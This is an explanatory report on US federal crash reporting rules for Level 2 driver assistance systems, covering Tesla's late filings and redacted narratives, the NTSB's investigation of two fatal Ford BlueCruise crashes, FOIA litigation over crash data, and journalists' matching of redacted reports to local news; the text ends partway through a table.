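A maker must report a crash of one of its Level 2 cars if the crash happened on a public road in the US, the Level 2 system was engaged, and at least one of these things happened:

- Someone died.
- Someone went to a hospital for medical treatment.
- A vehicle hit a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
- An airbag went off.

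A car maker's duty to report a crash doesn't depend on who was hurt or whose airbags deployed. If a Tesla on Autosteer hits a pickup truck and only the truck's airbags deploy, Tesla has to report the crash. A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including motorcyclists, people in wheelchairs, and drivers who have got out of a broken-down car.

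Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind swerves into a third vehicle. If someone alleges that the braking contributed, the maker must treat the crash as involving its own car, even though that car hit nothing.

NHTSA also defines "engaged" more broadly than usual. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to turn it on also counts, even if the system did not come on. At 70 mph a car covers almost 0.6 miles in 30 seconds, so a crash can be reportable even if the driver had been steering by hand for the last half mile.

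The agency says it keeps the window that long to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for mode confusion. Most of the mode-confusion crashes in its Autopilot investigation happened within five seconds of the accidental override, so a shorter window would probably catch most of them. But a long window prevents a maker from leaving out a crash because the driver or the software gave up control at the last moment. It also brings in crashes that had nothing to do with automation. Filing a report isn't an admission that the system caused the crash.

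### When the five days begin

The maker has five calendar days to report a crash after it gets "notice" of it, so a maker that hears of a crash on a Monday must report it by Saturday.

Notice means information from any source, inside or outside the company, in any form. NHTSA's examples include signals from the car, news stories, customer complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits. An allegation is enough to start the reporting period, even if the maker doesn't believe it or hasn't checked it. Some commenters on the order this year wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused because it wants to learn of crashes while the evidence is fresh, and verification would delay that.

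As a result, first reports often contain little detail. If the maker later receives materially new information on certain points, such as whether the system was engaged or how badly anyone was hurt, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. But according to NHTSA, a maker that learns from the car's data that an airbag went off may not know whether anyone was injured, and the order doesn't require it to take further steps to find out.

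A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Justice Department to sue to compel answers. At the full daily rate, one report filed 90 days late would cost about $2.5 million, and 56 such reports would reach the maximum. A penalty near the maximum would matter even to a large car maker, if NHTSA ever imposed one.

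All of this punishes a company for keeping quiet about what it knows. Nothing in the order punishes a company for knowing very little.

### What NHTSA relaxed in 2025

The deadlines used to be tighter. Under the original order, a maker had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). The 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline.

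| What happened in the Level 2 crash | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or a struck vulnerable road user | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment, but none of the above | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |

The last row shows the most important change. A Level 2 crash is no longer reportable if a tow truck takes the car away but nobody goes to a hospital, nobody on foot or on two wheels is hit and no airbag deploys. A tow-away still makes a crash reportable for automated driving systems, Levels 3 to 5. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) still lists a tow-away among the triggers for Level 2 cars, but the text of the order limits that trigger to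 cars with automated driving systems.

NHTSA's other changes mostly reduced paperwork. Two companies no longer both have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Companies also no longer have to file updates at fixed intervals when nothing has changed, or monthly reports when they have nothing to report.

The agency reasoned that minor crashes seldom give it information it can act on. That is fair for a scraped bumper, but a car that can't drive away is usually more badly damaged. The crashes most likely to go unreported now are probably those in which the car loses traction, which were common in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) criticized the new version for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport, though the group was also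 relieved that the program had survived. Reuters had reported in late 2024 that one of the incoming president's transition teams wanted to abolish it.

Dropping the tow-away crashes also makes the numbers harder to compare over time, since a fall in reports after June 2025 could simply mean that makers no longer send these in. This year NHTSA gave comparability with earlier data as a reason not to change the 30-second window.

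### Three invented crashes

Suppose a driver is using Autosteer on a wet freeway when the car slides into the median barrier and breaks a wheel. The car has to be towed, but no airbag deploys and the driver is unhurt. Tesla doesn't have to report this crash, even though Autosteer was on at impact. Tesla may not even know about it, because without an airbag deployment the car probably sent no data. In May 2025, Tesla would have had to report the same crash within five days of learning about it. If the car had been a driverless taxi, the operator would still have to report it today.

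Suppose a driver in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E switches off BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, as she nears her exit. She steers by hand for 12 seconds, then hits a car stopped on the ramp, and her airbag goes off. Ford must report the crash because 12 seconds is well inside the reporting window.

Ford might not realize this. The driver will probably tell her insurer, truthfully, that she was driving. According to the NTSB, the airbag module in that model keeps data from the five seconds before a crash but doesn't record whether BlueCruise was on. The driver-monitoring module records only while BlueCruise is engaged, and the BlueCruise module keeps only the last two seconds before the impact. None of the three would show that BlueCruise had been on 12 seconds earlier. Ford might be able to work it out from data the car had sent over the mobile network, if the car was in the right data program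 and someone looked.

The last car has no working connection. It runs off a rural road at night, and an ambulance takes the passenger to a hospital. The maker hears nothing until the passenger sues it eight months later, alleging that the lane-keeping and cruise control were both on. The five days start when the maker receives the lawsuit, so a report filed four days later is on time. The maker can't wait until it has examined the car or decided that the passenger is wrong. It has to report what it knows, say what it doesn't know, and update the report if it learns something new from the lawsuit. If the passenger had blamed only the tires and never mentioned automation, the maker probably wouldn't know that the crash was reportable, and the crash would probably never appear in NHTSA's data.

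Whether a report is late depends on when the maker found out about the crash, so a gap of many months between the crash and the report doesn't prove that the maker broke the rules.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA noticed gaps of that kind in Tesla's filings. On August 19, 2025, it opened an audit query, AQ25-002, titled *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). An audit query examines whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether a car is defective. Tesla had been reporting crashes months after they happened. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed.

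That explanation could mean two different things. The cars may have failed to transmit their data, in which case Tesla had no notice until it learned of the crashes some other way, and the reports may not have been legally late. Or the data may have arrived, but Tesla's systems failed to recognize it or pass it to the people who file the reports. In that case the reporting period probably began when the data arrived, because NHTSA's definition of notice includes information from internal sources and mentions "vehicle reports" by name.

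The second possibility is easy to imagine because, in the Key Largo case, Tesla failed for years to find a crash package it had received. But that crash happened before the order existed, and no public evidence shows that the late reports have the same cause.

Tesla eventually filed these reports, which is evidence against it trying to hide the crashes, but much weaker evidence about whether it was careful. The delays could also have affected NHTSA's Autopilot case, because more than half of the crashes in the agency's analysis came from Tesla's reports under the order. If Tesla was late in reporting crashes from the same period, the agency may have closed the case without counting some of them.

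On October 10, 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, and Tesla gave an initial response on November 21. In the covering letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts secret permanently. It said these parts show how its cars transmit data, how it identifies and investigates incidents, and how it assesses its own data sources. An outsider would need roughly this information to tell which of the two explanations is right.

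As of December 2026, more than fifteen months after opening the audit, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any findings, a penalty or a document closing the audit. Tesla reported many crashes long after they happened, but the agency hasn't yet said whether this broke the law.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

As far as the published evidence shows, Ford followed the rules in reporting two fatal crashes, but NHTSA didn't learn of one for two weeks and the other for a month.

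BlueCruise combines cruise control with lane centering, like Autopilot. On certain mapped highways, it also lets the driver take both hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. In 2024, two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es crashed eight days apart while in hands-free mode. The NTSB investigated both crashes and published its report on March 31, 2026.

The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. The Ford was doing about 75 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10, where the limit is 70. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Investigators never found out why, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver drunk. Another car had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the Ford hit the Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

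The Ford's driver had been following navigation directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the impact, he looked at the road three times for a total of one second, and no glance lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. Ford's system warns a driver who has looked away continuously for five seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. The system therefore rated him as attentive until the impact. It had warned him twice in the previous half minute, for longer looks away. The NTSB worked out that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

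At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, the other Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing next to the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his.

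The Ford's driver, who was 23, had been drinking. Two seconds before the crash, the camera photographed her holding a rectangular object, most likely a phone, at the top of the steering wheel, but the system recorded her as looking through the windshield. NTSB investigators put someone else in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there. The same error occurred consistently, because the camera sits on the steering column and can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the glass.

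The cars' other protections didn't help either. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never seen moving. Ford told the NTSB that the risk of braking for a road sign or an overpass is too great at those speeds. The owner's manual has general warnings about the cruise control but doesn't mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking didn't activate in either crash, and the NTSB thought the system probably couldn't handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night.

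The NTSB listed each driver's failure to respond first in its probable cause and attributed it to distraction and overreliance on the automation, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, it also named the Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it criticized Ford for letting the car so far exceed the speed limit. Ford has a feature that reads the limit and adjusts the cruise speed, but BlueCruise works without it, and even with it a driver can set a speed 20 mph over the limit.

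A camera aimed at the driver's eyes is probably a better check, on the whole, than the steering-wheel sensor that Tesla relied on for years, but drivers can pass either check and still crash. Both Ford drivers were passing the camera check when they crashed, and the Tesla drivers who hit fire trucks with their hands on the wheel were passing the sensor check. The NTSB has asked Ford to make its system add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

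### How Ford found out

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, thirteen days after it happened, because the driver had written about it on an owners' forum that Ford's staff read. The next day Ford got the police report and filed its own report with NHTSA.

Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash on April 4, 32 days after it happened. A state police officer had asked an NTSB investigator whether the board had any experience with BlueCruise, and the board then contacted Ford, which filed a report. The order at that time required a maker to report a death within one day of learning of it. Ford met that deadline for the San Antonio crash, and the NTSB doesn't suggest that Ford missed it for Philadelphia.

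Ford had been receiving data from both cars. One of its data programs logged BlueCruise's warnings to drivers. The last entry for the San Antonio car came six seconds before the crash, and the program logged a warning in the Philadelphia car 26 seconds before its crash. The Philadelphia car also had a feature called 911 Assist switched on, which began calling the emergency services about two seconds after the impact. Ford received some crash data from that feature, but the data included nothing about BlueCruise.

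In the Philadelphia case, Ford apparently held one record showing that the car had crashed and another showing that BlueCruise had been on less than 30 seconds earlier, but nobody had connected them. NHTSA defines notice so broadly that one could argue Ford had notice of the crash that same night. The NTSB doesn't argue this and instead treats the failure as a gap in the design of the programs, which Ford had set up to evaluate BlueCruise, not to find crashes. For example, the programs don't transmit whether an airbag deployed, which is the most obvious sign of a reportable crash.

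Ford mostly relies on people telling it things. At least 92 percent of the incidents it screens come through its insurance service program, and most of them turn out to have nothing to do with BlueCruise. From July 2021 to December 2025 Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes under the order:

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| A complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
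| Data from the car | 2 |
| Other known sources, including the forum post and the NTSB's call | 4 |
| Not clear from NHTSA's data | 11 |

Even the two crashes in the third row are doubtful. One involved a system that Ford was still testing, and in the other, according to the written description, the driver reported the crash. So Ford's data programs may never have alerted the company to a reportable crash in a customer's car. Three of the 35 crashes were fatal, and Ford learned of two of them, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, more or less by luck. There were probably other crashes of this kind that Ford never heard about.

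### Why Tesla files most of the reports

The NTSB counted the reports in NHTSA's data by maker, up to December 2025.

| Maker | Level 2 crashes reported since July 2021 |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| The next two makers | 99 and 60 |
| Eight makers, including Ford | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine makers | Fewer than 10 each |

(Ford's figure is 31 in NHTSA's charts and 35 in its files. The NTSB thinks NHTSA probably decided that a few of the reports hadn't been necessary.)

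Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the crashes in the table. The table includes only crashes that makers found out about, and Tesla finds out about far more of its crashes than its competitors do. Its share therefore doesn't show that Autopilot and FSD crash vastly more often than anything else on the road.

Two makers can both follow the reporting rules and still report very different numbers of crashes. For example, each maker's Level 2 cars might have 1,000 reportable crashes in a year. If one maker's cars send it a signal whenever an airbag goes off, it might learn of 900. If the other relies on customers to complain and to mention that the system was on, it might learn of 50. Even if both report every crash they know of on time, the first maker's cars would look 18 times as dangerous as the second's.

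The NTSB found that 83 percent of Tesla's reports came from telematics, meaning data the car sends to its maker. About 74 percent of all the reports in the database came from telematics, and 95 percent of those were Tesla's. Other makers have few reports even though they also have many Level 2 cars. An industry study with NHTSA found that 54 percent of model-year 2023 vehicles from nine large makers, including Ford, could center themselves in their lane, and such cars also have adaptive cruise control. Those nine makers sell most of the cars in the US. It isn't plausible that a fleet of that size has had only a few hundred reportable crashes in four and a half years.

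Leaving out the reports that came from telematics would cut Tesla's share from 85 percent to about 56 percent, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's percentages. Tesla would have a little over 400 reports from other sources, such as complaints and claims, and the rest of the industry a little over 300. If Tesla had no telematics, its share would probably be higher than 56 percent, because customers would have told it about some of the crashes it learned of from the car.

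More than half is still a large share for one company, and unequal data doesn't explain all of it. Tesla's systems may be involved in more crashes, for the reasons NHTSA gave when it called the company an outlier. Tesla owners may also use the systems more, and on more kinds of road. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because makers don't have to report how many Level 2 cars they have sold or how far people have driven them. Because of this gap and the bias in the data, the totals can't show whether Tesla's systems are less safe than other makers'.

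Tesla's own count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla can miss a crash as easily as anyone else if it puts someone in a hospital without setting off an airbag or a similar device. Tesla also reported some crashes months late and may not have reported others yet.

The volume of reports also seems to be growing fast. NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year from roughly 43 makers, which it says is in line with what it has received under the 2025 rules. The NTSB's figures work out to an average of about 640 crashes a year since 2021. The two numbers may not count the same thing, since one crash can produce more than one report. Even so, the gap is large, and dropping the tow-away crashes should have reduced the number of reports. NHTSA based its estimate partly on the spread of partial automation and drivers' growing acceptance of it.

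NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system and says it isn't meant for comparing technologies. The reports have given the agency useful leads for its investigations. For that purpose, the thin reporting from other makers is a bigger problem than the heavy reporting from Tesla. The agency could notice a pattern in Tesla's crashes because it had hundreds to examine. If BlueCruise or another system has a similar flaw, the current order may bring in a handful of reports a year, and some of those will depend on a driver posting about the crash online.

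## How much of a crash report can the public see?

NHTSA publishes the reports it has received under the Standing General Order about once a month, in spreadsheets that anyone can download. For a typical Tesla crash, the spreadsheets list the car's model and year, the city, the month, the type of road, the speed before the crash and the worst injury. They usually don't explain what happened, because Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the written account. Judges have mostly allowed this, so reporters have been reconstructing crashes from police statements, local news and leaked files.

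### The three fields a maker can ask to keep secret

A maker can claim that part of its report is confidential business information. On its page about the order, NHTSA lists three published fields for which it accepts such claims:

- the version of the driver assistance system
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions the system is meant for
- the narrative, a short account of what happened before, during and after the crash

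The software version, design-domain and narrative fields are probably the most useful in the file. With the version, a reader could separate Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes and probably tell whether a car already had the 2023 recall update. The design-domain field would show how often Teslas crash on roads that Tesla never meant Autopilot for, which has worried the NTSB since the Williston crash. Only the narrative has room to explain that a driver had a foot on the accelerator, or that another car ran a red light.

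To withhold a field, the maker marks it as confidential and sends its reasons to NHTSA's chief counsel. NHTSA then prints a standard redaction notice in the public file and keeps the information secret until the chief counsel rules on the claim, so the field stays hidden if that ruling never comes. In its guide to the spreadsheets, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), NHTSA warns that a redacted version field shows only that the maker has made a claim, not that the agency has agreed.

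NHTSA removes some details on its own initiative to protect people's privacy. It cuts the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, gives the month of the crash but not the day, and leaves out the exact location.

NHTSA often asks for more information than the report form contains, and Tesla claims confidentiality for those answers too. In December 2025 Tesla asked the agency's chief counsel to keep data on 22 reported crashes confidential, and in March 2026 it made a similar request for eight. NHTSA filed both requests under its investigation of FSD in poor visibility. In the March letter, Tesla argued for the submission as a whole that releasing it would cause the company "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, which data its cars record and send, and how it investigates incidents.

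When a company claims confidentiality for an entire answer, the public gets a memo instead. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) is one example. Tesla had given the agency its answer in meetings, and the memo states that no public version exists.

### How often Tesla and other makers use it

The figures people usually quote come from Electrek, an electric vehicle news site that is strongly critical of Tesla's driver assistance. Its *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, and the software version and design-domain field in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none of their narratives.

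ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* gives the same percentages and puts the number of Tesla reports at 3,763, which would mean the public can read the narrative in about four of them. ArenaEV appears to have taken its figures from Electrek, so its article doesn't independently confirm them.

Electrek says Tesla has withheld narratives at this rate every year since 2019, but the order dates from 2021, so Electrek must be sorting the reports by crash date. Its total of nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes is also much higher than the 2,439 that the NTSB counted up to December 2025. New crashes in 2026 explain some of the difference, and Electrek may be counting more than one report for some crashes. Neither problem would change the percentage much. Tesla is not the only company that makes these claims, and NHTSA has also had to defend in court its withholding of information submitted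 by other makers. But no one seems to dispute that Tesla withholds nearly all of its narratives, and Tesla has defended the practice before a judge.

Tesla has more at stake than its rivals. Ford has reported only a few dozen crashes, so readers can learn little from its narratives about how BlueCruise performs. Tesla has reported thousands, drawing mostly on data from the cars. If the narratives and versions were public, competitors could learn much more from Tesla's reports than from any other company's. People want this information made public because they could learn more from it too.

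The secrecy also makes NHTSA's work harder to check. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's narratives for more than half of the crashes. The public can read the agency's conclusions about those crashes but not most of the narratives behind them.

### What a narrative can change

Tesla used to withhold the narratives of crashes involving its driverless Robotaxi service as well, and was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every narrative. In May 2026 it filed new versions of the old reports without the confidentiality claims, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

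All 17 crashes happened in Austin, Texas, between July 2025 and March 2026 and involved a 2026 Model Y with a safety monitor in the car. In six, the Tesla was standing still when something hit it. In one of these, an SUV crept into its rear bumper at a red light, and in another, a pedicab clipped its mirror. Without the narratives, the public would have seen those six in Tesla's crash count with no sign that other people had caused them.

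The narratives also showed that remote operators were driving in some of the crashes. In July 2025, a car had stopped and its safety monitor had asked for help when a remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Someone had a minor injury. Anyone reading only the other fields would have guessed that the software was driving. Another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade in January 2026. But the software was in control when cars hit a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole.

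Electrek, which had criticized the secrecy for months, acknowledged that most of the crashes weren't the software's fault. Tesla had apparently been hiding information that mostly helped it. This doesn't show what is in the Level 2 narratives, but it is a reason not to assume that every blacked-out field contains something damning.

### Exemption 4 and its test

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government got from someone else. If the requester sues, the agency must justify what it withheld. Judges usually decide these cases without a trial, based on written statements from the agency and the company.

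The information has to be commercial and come from outside the government. Car makers' crash data easily meets both requirements, and the parties in the Tesla cases have argued about the rest of the test.

The information also has to be confidential. Courts used to ask whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Tesla still refers to substantial competitive harm in its letters to NHTSA.

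But Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, and an agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects. For Exemption 4, the agency must show how disclosure would hurt the company, and a general statement that the information is sensitive isn't enough.

To keep a field secret, a car maker must have consistently kept that information private and must give a believable account of the harm that disclosure would cause. The information's importance to the public isn't part of the test. Under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, a judge does weigh the public interest against privacy.

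### Greenspan v. DOT

In September 2025 Judge Friedrich, a federal judge in Washington, applied this test to records of NHTSA's oversight of Tesla. Greenspan had asked for the records and sued the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency. Tesla and the government won on every point. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarizes the ruling.

A Tesla director of field reliability engineering swore that the company treats the documents as proprietary, restricts them even internally, and shares them with consultants only under nondisclosure agreements. Greenspan didn't dispute this, or that NHTSA had assured Tesla it would keep the material secret. He argued that similar information had already come out in news stories and leaks. The judge replied that a requester has to point to the same information, and that it must have become public through an official disclosure.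 Under that rule, a leak of Tesla's files doesn't require NHTSA to release the same files.

Greenspan also argued that Tesla's confidentiality claims had expired, making the documents public by default, because NHTSA ruled on them late. Under NHTSA's rules, the agency will rule on a claim within 20 working days of a request for the information, or 30 in unusual circumstances. NHTSA had taken longer, often granting Tesla's claims the day before it had to produce documents. The judge rejected the argument because nothing in the rules makes a claim expire, and an agency that is slow to act doesn't lose its right to use an exemption. She also declined to treat the delays as bad faith.

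The judge accepted the government's case on harm because it had sorted the documents into dozens of categories and explained the damage for each. Greenspan thought harm was unlikely, since enthusiasts had already taken their Teslas apart and published what they found. The judge thought those publications could make the harm worse, because a competitor might combine the public information with the official records or use the records to confirm it.

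The deadline ruling probably matters most for crash reports. NHTSA has a target for deciding on a confidentiality claim but faces no penalty for missing it, and the public can't see the information while a claim is pending. The agency has a reason to leave claims undecided, since each one takes work to review and someone will complain about any decision.

People who request records from NHTSA sometimes win in court. A researcher asked for the data behind the agency's claim that crashes fell after Tesla introduced Autosteer, and the agency refused. He sued and won, according to Wolfe's *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits*.

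### The Washington Post's suit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 to get the hidden parts of the crash reports. Tesla joined the case on the agency's side, and in June 2025 it asked the judge to rule against the newspaper.

Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it in two ways. First, as Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reported, competitors could use the data to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performs and how many crashes each one had been in. They would normally have to spend a lot of money to learn this. Second, Tesla's reputation could suffer. Tesla warned that rivals might "draw speculative conclusions" about a version or feature, which could well be wrong, and advertise their own systems at Tesla's expense (quoted in Hurd, 2025, *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries 'Competitive Harm' Over Self-Driving Crash Data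 Disclosure*). NHTSA agreed with Tesla.

Tesla's two arguments conflict a little. If rivals could use the data to measure how well a version works, conclusions drawn from it wouldn't be merely speculative. They probably couldn't, because without mileage they could count a version's crashes but not calculate its crash rate. That weakens Tesla's first argument, about competition, and strengthens its second, about speculation. But a misleading crash count for Tesla as a whole is already public, and the missing fields would help people interpret it more fairly.

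Hurd thought the real worry was that the data might put buyers off. That is plausible, but a company can fear lost sales and also be right that its rivals would exploit the data.

The Post's lawyers replied that Tesla doesn't keep the versions secret, since owners can see which software and hardware their own cars have, Teslarati reported.

On March 25, 2026, the judge in *WP Co. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* ruled partly for each side. The fullest public account is in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of decisions under the Freedom of Information Act.

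| Information | Exemption NHTSA used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | 4 (commercial) | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's narratives | 4 (commercial) | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's design-domain field | 4 (commercial) | NHTSA hasn't shown harm, and the question stays open |
| Information from other makers | 4 (commercial) | NHTSA hasn't justified withholding it |
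| Exact crash locations | 6 (privacy) | Open until the judge has more information |

**Other makers' information.** NHTSA pointed out that the makers had requested confidentiality and that it had granted their requests. The judge accepted this as a sign, but not proof, that the makers keep the information private. NHTSA needed evidence of how each company actually treats its data, and it didn't have enough for makers other than Tesla.

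NHTSA's evidence about Tesla's versions and narratives also had gaps, but Tesla was in the case and filled them with its own statement. The judge looked at how Tesla treats the information, not at what is usual in the industry, so the fact that Ford and GM publish their narratives didn't help the Post.

The judge also rejected the newspaper's argument that the data isn't secret because owners can see it. A driver can see one car's data on the touchscreen or in a phone app, but that doesn't make the same data public for thousands of cars. The judge seems right about secrecy, since no owner could assemble the whole file. But the ruling also gives the full collection, which is what would be useful for judging safety, more protection than any single entry.

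The judge gave weight to NHTSA's record of "routinely" granting Tesla's claims, with few exceptions, because Tesla had reasonably come to rely on it. That reasoning is a bit circular, since NHTSA's years of granting the claims are now part of the reason it may keep granting them. An agency that wanted more openness would have to tell makers in advance that it was changing its practice.

The judge followed other courts in holding that foreseeable harm means real harm to the company's business that would discourage others from giving the government similar information. Such discouragement is less plausible here than in other cases because car makers are required to file these reports. But disclosure could still discourage them from writing detailed narratives, since a maker can satisfy the form with two bland sentences.

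FOIA Advisor describes the design-domain field both as improperly redacted and as the subject of a "genuine dispute" about harm, two descriptions that don't quite fit together. Mealey's' *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) makes the second, narrower description more likely. It reports that the judge couldn't conclude that NHTSA had met its burden on harm, so the agency and Tesla have another chance to meet it.

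A rival would probably gain little from this field. It shows whether a car was somewhere the maker had designed the system for, and Tesla already publishes those limits in its manuals. But a high number of crashes outside those limits would support the NTSB's case that Tesla should restrict where the system works, and a low number would help Tesla.

NHTSA withheld crash addresses, zip codes and coordinates to protect the privacy of the people involved. The judge thought their privacy interest was barely more than trivial, because a location in a spreadsheet doesn't identify anyone by itself. The judge called the public interest argued by the Post "not insignificant", but wanted to know more about the privacy risk before weighing the two. Reporters now identify people in these crashes without the coordinates. This supports the privacy concern, because it shows that the data can lead to names,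 but it also shows that withholding locations doesn't prevent that.

The judge found that NHTSA had met its duty to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. So the agency doesn't have to publish Tesla's narratives with only the sensitive phrases blacked out.

The ruling doesn't seem to have made more of Tesla's reports public. The design-domain field was still redacted in a Tesla fatal-crash report that Electrek examined in September 2026. An appeal would normally have to wait until the judge decides the open questions.

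Tesla now publishes narratives for Robotaxi, which could matter if anyone brings another case, because the test is whether a company customarily and actually keeps this kind of information private. Tesla could argue that a handful of supervised robotaxis in one city isn't comparable to a fleet of customers' cars, and a judge who looks at each category separately might agree.

### Leaked files and matched reports

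Journalists have tried for several years to get around the redactions, and their largest single source has been a leak. In May 2023 the German business newspaper Handelsblatt began publishing stories based on the "Tesla Files", about 100 gigabytes of internal data that insiders had given it. The files included lists of customers' complaints about driver assistance from 2015 to early 2022. Handelsblatt counted more than 2,400 complaints about cars accelerating by themselves and more than 1,500 about braking, including cars that braked for no reason.

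Complaints are allegations, and drivers who report sudden acceleration have sometimes pressed the wrong pedal, so the files are better evidence of what customers told Tesla than of what its cars did. Some complaints came from outside the US and covered incidents that Tesla would not have had to report to NHTSA. Tesla said former employees had taken the data in breach of its rules.

The Wall Street Journal published a more systematic attempt in 2024. Its reporters collected crash reports from individual states and matched them to the reports Tesla had filed under the order, which by then numbered more than 1,000. They reconstructed 222 crashes. In 44 of these, the Tesla had veered suddenly, and in 31 it had failed to stop or yield for something in front of it. The Journal also obtained video and data from some of the cars.

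The Journal's reporters could sort the crashes by type without Tesla's narrative because a police report describes the crash and often includes a diagram. The 222 crashes weren't a random sample, since matching a crash depended on what each state would release and how well its records fitted the federal file. The Journal's counts are therefore good evidence that these kinds of crash happen repeatedly, but weak evidence of what share of Autopilot crashes they make up.

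### How Electrek matches a crash

In August 2026 Electrek began doing something similar for fatal crashes, using mostly local news. Electrek describes the steps:

1. Take a report of a fatal crash from NHTSA's file and note what Tesla hasn't redacted: the city and state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time.
2. Convert the time. The file uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is several hours ahead of American clocks.
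3. Search local news and police statements for a deadly crash in that city at that time.
4. Check that the vehicle and the outcome agree.
5. Make sure that no other crash that month fits.

Electrek then compares what Tesla told the government with what the police told the public. It also asks the police for their records, including any that show whether Tesla gave them the car's raw data or only its own interpretation.

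*Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) gives the police account of a crash in Batavia, Illinois. At about 4:19 p.m. on March 25, 2026, a Model Y going south on Randall Road tried to turn left onto McKee Street and hit an oncoming Dodge pickup. Maggie Espinosa, a 37-year-old teacher with five children, was in the front passenger seat and died of her injuries. The driver and two other people were hurt. News outlets reported it as an ordinary intersection crash.

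Illinois is five hours behind UTC in late March, so this crash should appear in the federal file at around 21:19. Lambert found a Tesla report in which a 2026 Model Y turned left at an intersection at 24 mph and struck the front of a pickup that had the right of way. Tesla marked the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and reported having event data recorder readings, telematics and video from the car. It withheld the system's version, the design-domain field and the narrative.

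The match looks sound, because it is unlikely that two new Model Ys hit pickups while turning left in the same small city in the same month, with a death each time. According to Lambert's headline, Tesla confirmed that FSD was on, but Tesla withheld the field that names the product. Electrek infers FSD from the left turn, which Autosteer doesn't make, but that inference holds only if the system was steering during the turn. The reporting window is 30 seconds long, so a driver could have used Autosteer along Randall Road and then taken the wheel to turn left, and Tesla would still have had to report the system as engaged. FSD seems more likely, but only Tesla and NHTSA have the narrative and the video, either of which would settle the question.

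### The matches so far

By October 15, 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more deaths from the federal filings.

| Place | What the public heard | What Tesla reported to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | A Model 3 left the road and hit a park pool, possibly after a medical episode | System on, 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | A truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a lane of Interstate 4 | System on, 0 mph |
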